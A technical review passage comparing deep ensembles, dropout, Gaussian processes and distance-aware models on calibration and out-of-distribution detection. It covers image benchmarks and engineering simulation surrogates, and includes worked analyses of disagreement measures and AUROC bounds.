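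For such an ensemble, predictive entropy is a safer score than mutual information, which is zero when every member predicts uniform probabilities. The ensemble also can't recover information that every extractor has discarded, such as the red square's shape.

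## How ensembles and distance-aware models perform under real shifts

Ensembles became a standard choice for problems where errors have serious consequences because they did better than the alternatives in early comparisons on shifted data. Later studies mostly confirm that they perform well, but dispute that disagreement among their members is the reason.

### The early case for ensembles

A classifier is calibrated if the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested how well calibration holds up on increasingly corrupted images and on shifted text and advertising data. Every method got worse as the shift grew, but ensembles usually worsened least. Temperature scaling did well on unshifted test data but fell behind under strong shifts.

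Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) offered an explanation in *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective*. They found that networks trained from different random starts made different predictions, whereas variants sampled around one trained network mostly agreed. Dropout and similar methods stay close to a single solution, so they tend to miss functions that an ensemble includes.

This is compatible with the finding that all members can rely on the same simple feature, because two networks can make different mistakes and still ignore the same information.

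### Holding the members' own uncertainty fixed

An ensemble can become more uncertain because its members each lose confidence or because they disagree more. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p by

U(p) = 1 − Σ p(c)², summed over the classes c

which is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.9 for a uniform one over ten classes. For an ensemble it splits exactly into

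U(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ U(pₘ) + Σ Var(p(c))

where the last term adds up the variance of the members' probabilities over the classes.

Abe and colleagues trained ten five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, each with a different architecture, and three on ImageNet. Their shifted test sets kept the training classes but used newly collected photographs, photographs from another source, or corrupted copies. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images overall. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the disagreement was almost the same, differing by about 1% in their main examples.

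An invented example shows how both observations can be true.

| Members' own uncertainty | Disagreement | Share of familiar images | Share of shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02 | 90% | 60% |
| High | 0.10 | 10% | 40% |

Average disagreement nearly doubles, from 0.028 on the familiar images to 0.052 on the shifted ones, but it is the same in both groups at each level of member uncertainty. The average rises only because more of the shifted images fall in the lower row, where disagreement is higher.

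To test whether the remaining differences were real, they pooled the two sets of images, split them at random 100 times, and recomputed the difference each time. Many of the observed differences were no larger than chance would produce. Some were larger, such as for one architecture under the heaviest Gaussian noise, but these exceptions were not consistent across architectures or types of shift.

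If disagreement has the same distribution for familiar and shifted images at each level of member uncertainty, it can't help tell them apart once that level is known.

### The Gaussian process control

Abe and colleagues also checked that this kind of comparison can detect epistemic uncertainty where it exists. They drew 25 training points between 0 and 5, with noise variance sin²(x) + 0.01, and used an exact Gaussian process to make predictions from −5 to 5. Because sin² is symmetric around zero, the noise levels have the same range on both sides of zero. At equal noise, the variance of the Gaussian process was much higher on the side without training data.

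The analogy with classifiers is incomplete, though. The noise in this control is a fixed function of x, so it doesn't change where data is lacking. A classifier's own uncertainty does respond to unfamiliar images, for example when its features shrink, so holding that uncertainty fixed removes part of the effect of the shift as well as the noise. The experiment therefore shows that ensembles do react to shifted images, but that most of the reaction is already present in the members' own uncertainty. It did not test objects from new classes, so this may not hold for them.

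### A larger network that improves on the same images

On every image, the variance term also equals the members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's Brier score, by the same algebra as Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. The members' disagreement on an image is therefore exactly the amount by which averaging their predictions improves the Brier score.

Abe and colleagues tested whether a larger network improves predictions on the same images as an ensemble does. An ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single wider network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. Their image-by-image improvements over one ResNet-18 correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new images. The correlation was about as high between two equally good ensembles, or between two equally good single networks. Images on which ensemble members disagree strongly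 thus tend to be ones on which a larger network would also do better.

Across a large collection of networks, performance on familiar images largely predicted performance on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. This held for accuracy, log loss, the Brier score and one measure of calibration error. Ensembles that mixed architectures also did no better than the trend. On another common calibration measure, ensembles did somewhat better than the trend on the newly collected CIFAR-10 images, but not on the other two shifted sets.

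The findings of Ovadia and colleagues still hold. An ensemble handles shift better than one of its members, but a single network that matches the ensemble on familiar data should handle it about equally well. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training such a network is not always straightforward, so an ensemble may still be the easier way to get the same performance.

### Turbulence outside the training region

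Engineering simulations allow a stricter test because researchers can compute the right answer for any input. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained networks to reproduce a formula that fluid simulations use to approximate turbulence. The formula takes two inputs, which describe how a flow stretches and rotates, and returns three coefficients. The ensemble had 40 small ReLU networks.

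The formula differs on either side of a boundary in the input space. Grogan and colleagues trained on one side and examined predictions on both, then swapped the sides. In the table, error is root mean squared error, and the score is total negative log-likelihood in millions, where lower is better.

| Method | Error, first split | Score, first split | Error, second split | Score, second split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
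| Ensemble | 0.038 | −5.9 | 0.041 | −5.5 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.018 | −3.6 | 0.028 | −4.4 |
| Gaussian process with inducing points | 0.021 | −4.1 | 0.059 | 8.8 |
| Gaussian over the network's weights | 0.028 | −2.8 | 0.082 | −2.0 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 1,174 | 0.059 | 22,610 |

With training data from the whole input space, the ensemble's error was only 0.0005, so leaving out one side increased it more than eightyfold.

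In the second split, the largest errors were not at the points furthest from the training data. The other methods' uncertainty mostly grew with distance, while the ensemble's followed the errors more closely. But the ensemble was overconfident along the border of the training region, where the errors began to rise sharply. The change of branch at that border may explain this, since the training data contain little information about what lies beyond it.

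In the first split, the ensemble was overconfident across the region left out of training, and both Gaussian processes gave more reliable estimates there. The ensemble still had the best likelihood score of the five methods. If the scores include the training region, as the maps of error and uncertainty do, much of the ensemble's advantage would have come from that region, where its predictions were accurate and its uncertainty was low. Grogan and colleagues conclude that the ensemble is the best method overall. The results support that conclusion for the likelihood score, but not for warning an engineer that an input is outside the training region.

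### A crash simulation with a shared bias

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) reports an ensemble whose members disagreed far too little even without a clear shift. The 90 simulations showed a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier and differed only in the thickness of two steel parts. Ten transformers trained on 85 of them and predicted how far a point on the front of the beam would move at each of 101 time steps. The ensemble's mean plus or minus two standard deviations should contain the true value about 95% of the time, but on the remaining five simulations it did so 42% of the time.

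| Test simulation | Average width of band | Share of true values inside |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 mm | 5% |
| 37 | 3.7 mm | 6% |
| 83 | 10.0 mm | 65% |
| 5 | 11.1 mm | 67% |
| 33 | 11.1 mm | 67% |

Nine of the ensemble's ten members had nearly identical test errors of about 2.5%, but the tenth had trained poorly and had an error of 6.7%. In simulations 16 and 37, the nine good members agreed closely and were wrong in the same direction. Chavare attributes the wider bands in the other three simulations to the poor member.

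The arithmetic makes this plausible. If nine members make the same prediction and the tenth differs by d, the standard deviation is 0.3d and the band is 1.2d wide, so one member about 9 mm from the rest would produce a band of 11 mm. The ensemble's better coverage came largely from a failed training run, and removing that member for its poor accuracy would have made the bands even less reliable.

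A single network with dropout at test time had bands about 14 mm wide that contained every true value, but its average error was 4.5%, compared with the ensemble's 2.9%. The results show that ten members can agree on a biased answer inside the range of the training data, but five simulations and one point on the beam are too few to establish that dropout is generally better calibrated.

Rescaling uncertainty bands on held-out simulations can correct their average width. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) compared an ensemble, dropout and a Gaussian process output layer on a large dataset of air flow around cars. After rescaling, all three methods' bands contained close to the intended share of true values on familiar designs. Each method also generally gave higher uncertainty where its errors were larger. The methods ranked differently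 on datasets of airfoils and car crashes, and the ranking also depended on the measure.

Tangsali and colleagues trained the Gaussian process version on cars with sloping rears, then applied it to other body styles. Its uncertainty was concentrated around the changed rear and was highest for estate cars. A distance-aware model should respond this way, though the researchers caution that feature collapse would remove this signal.

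### Two classes and an unlimited input

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) used inputs with no upper limit. They generated two datasets of points in the plane, with two overlapping classes whose distances from the origin followed different gamma distributions. Most points lay within 20 or 30 units of the origin, while the unfamiliar test points lay either 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units away.

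All six methods tested were reasonably well calibrated on familiar points. On unfamiliar points, both nearer and more distant, the ReLU ensembles predicted a class with near certainty, and the standard deviation of their members' probabilities was close to zero. The members diverged in only one ensemble, which was trained on 5,000 points from one of the datasets. A Gaussian process kept its predicted probability near 0.5, with high uncertainty.

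Near-certainty was not always wrong, however. In one dataset, both distributions have a shape parameter of 3, with scales of 2 and 4. The true logit gap in favour of the wider class is then

r/4 − ln 8

which gives that class a probability of about 95% at r = 20 and practically 100% at r = 100. In the outer part of the ordinary test data, the networks' predictions matched the true probabilities almost perfectly. They extrapolate in straight lines, and in this dataset the true logit gap is a straight line along every ray. In the other dataset, the same networks misjudged the probabilities in the outer part.

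Grefsrud and colleagues also gave both classes the same distribution, so the correct probability for each class was 0.5 everywhere. The ensembles' predictions for unfamiliar points then varied greatly with the direction from the origin and with the training settings. In the main experiments, replacing the ReLU units with tanh units sometimes raised the uncertainty far from the training data.

### Detecting new inputs and staying calibrated

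Distance-aware models did well against ensembles in the papers that introduced them. DUQ matched or exceeded an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, SNGP was competitive with an ensemble, and DDU did about as well as an ensemble on several image datasets. These comparisons used different networks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods against one another.

They also mostly concerned detection, which requires only that unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones, while calibration requires confidence to match how often the model is right. Squaring every confidence score, for example, leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged but turns a correct 0.8 into an incorrect 0.64.

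In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested the calibration of distance-aware models under gradually increasing shifts. They also extended the models to semantic segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel. The models detected unfamiliar inputs well but were poorly calibrated under shift, which Postels and colleagues considered a serious obstacle to using them.

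Distance from the training data does not determine how often a model is wrong. A network may classify most blurred photographs correctly and most drawings incorrectly, even if both are equally far from its training images. A confidence score based only on distance would be the same for both groups, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

### The newest benchmark

The November 2026 benchmark in *probly* compares several of these methods on the same tests. It omits DUE and includes DUQ only in the CIFAR-10 results. The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s fine-tuned on ImageNet. The "near" test sets contain objects similar to the training classes, and the "far" sets contain images such as digits, textures and scenes. The table gives the AUROC for detecting each kind, averaged over three runs.

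| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.1% | 92.8% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| DDU | 89.9% | 93.5% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| DUQ | 85.7% | 90.2% | – | – |
| SNGP | 84.7% | 88.4% | 75.2% | 76.7% |

The ensemble beat the single network in every column, while SNGP and DUQ did not beat it in any. DDU matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10 but was almost ten points worse than a single network on ImageNet's near sets. One of these sets contains the classes most easily confused with the training classes. The features of its images probably lie inside the clusters that DDU learned, where the density is high. ImageNet, like CIFAR-100, also has fewer training images per class than features, which makes the clusters hard to estimate.

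The ImageNet networks all began from publicly released weights. If the ensemble's members shared the same starting weights, they had less room to differ than members trained from scratch, which might explain why the ensemble gained only 0.6 points on the near sets. Fine-tuning may also have handicapped SNGP, because it imposed SNGP's constraint on the weights of a network trained without it.

The labels "near" and "far" only roughly predicted difficulty. The ensemble scored 71.7% on the near set of easily confused classes but 84.9% on the other near set, which was higher than its score on either far set. With CIFAR-10, it scored slightly lower on photographs of places, which count as far, than on the near objects from CIFAR-100.

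### Which disagreement to measure

The ranking also depends on how one measures disagreement. The table uses mutual information to measure the ensemble's disagreement. With the variance that Abe and colleagues used, the ensemble's score on the easier of ImageNet's near sets drops from 84.9% to 78.7%, which is more than most of the differences between methods.

A third measure compares the probability each member gives to its own top class with the probability it gives to the ensemble's top class. It is zero whenever all members have the same top class. Using it lowered the ensemble's score on CIFAR-100 objects from 90.1% to 79.9%. For SNGP, with predictions sampled from its distribution over output weights, the score fell from 84.7% to 56.3%, not far above chance. *probly* attributes this to the members having the same top class for most inputs, familiar or not.

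That explanation can't be right for the ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-100. If the members have the same top class for a share b of the unfamiliar images, those images have a score of zero. At best they tie with familiar images, and a tie counts half, so the AUROC is at most 1 − b/2. An AUROC of 79.9% means that b is at most about 40%, so the members must have disagreed about the top class for at least about 60% of the unfamiliar images. For SNGP, the same calculation allows agreement on up to 87% of them.

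This is good evidence that the members of an ordinary ensemble can disagree about new objects when the photographs contain many features that the members could use. It doesn't settle whether the members' own uncertainty would have detected the same objects equally well, a question Abe and colleagues raised.

Other ways of interpreting an ensemble may get more information from its members' predictions. One method in the benchmark, the credal wrapper, uses these predictions to define a range of possible probabilities for each class. It scored 91.8% on CIFAR-10's near set and 95.2% on the far sets, higher than any method in the table above.

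The benchmark also measured how well uncertainty identifies mistakes on familiar images by rejecting each model's most uncertain predictions. On ImageNet, the accuracy averaged over all rejection rates was 93.5% for the ensemble, 92.8% for DDU, 92.7% for a single network and 89.2% for SNGP. *probly* recommends ensembles to users who need one method for several tasks, and DDU where training several networks takes too much compute. For unfamiliar objects that resemble the training classes, the results on ImageNet's near sets are a reason to test DDU first.
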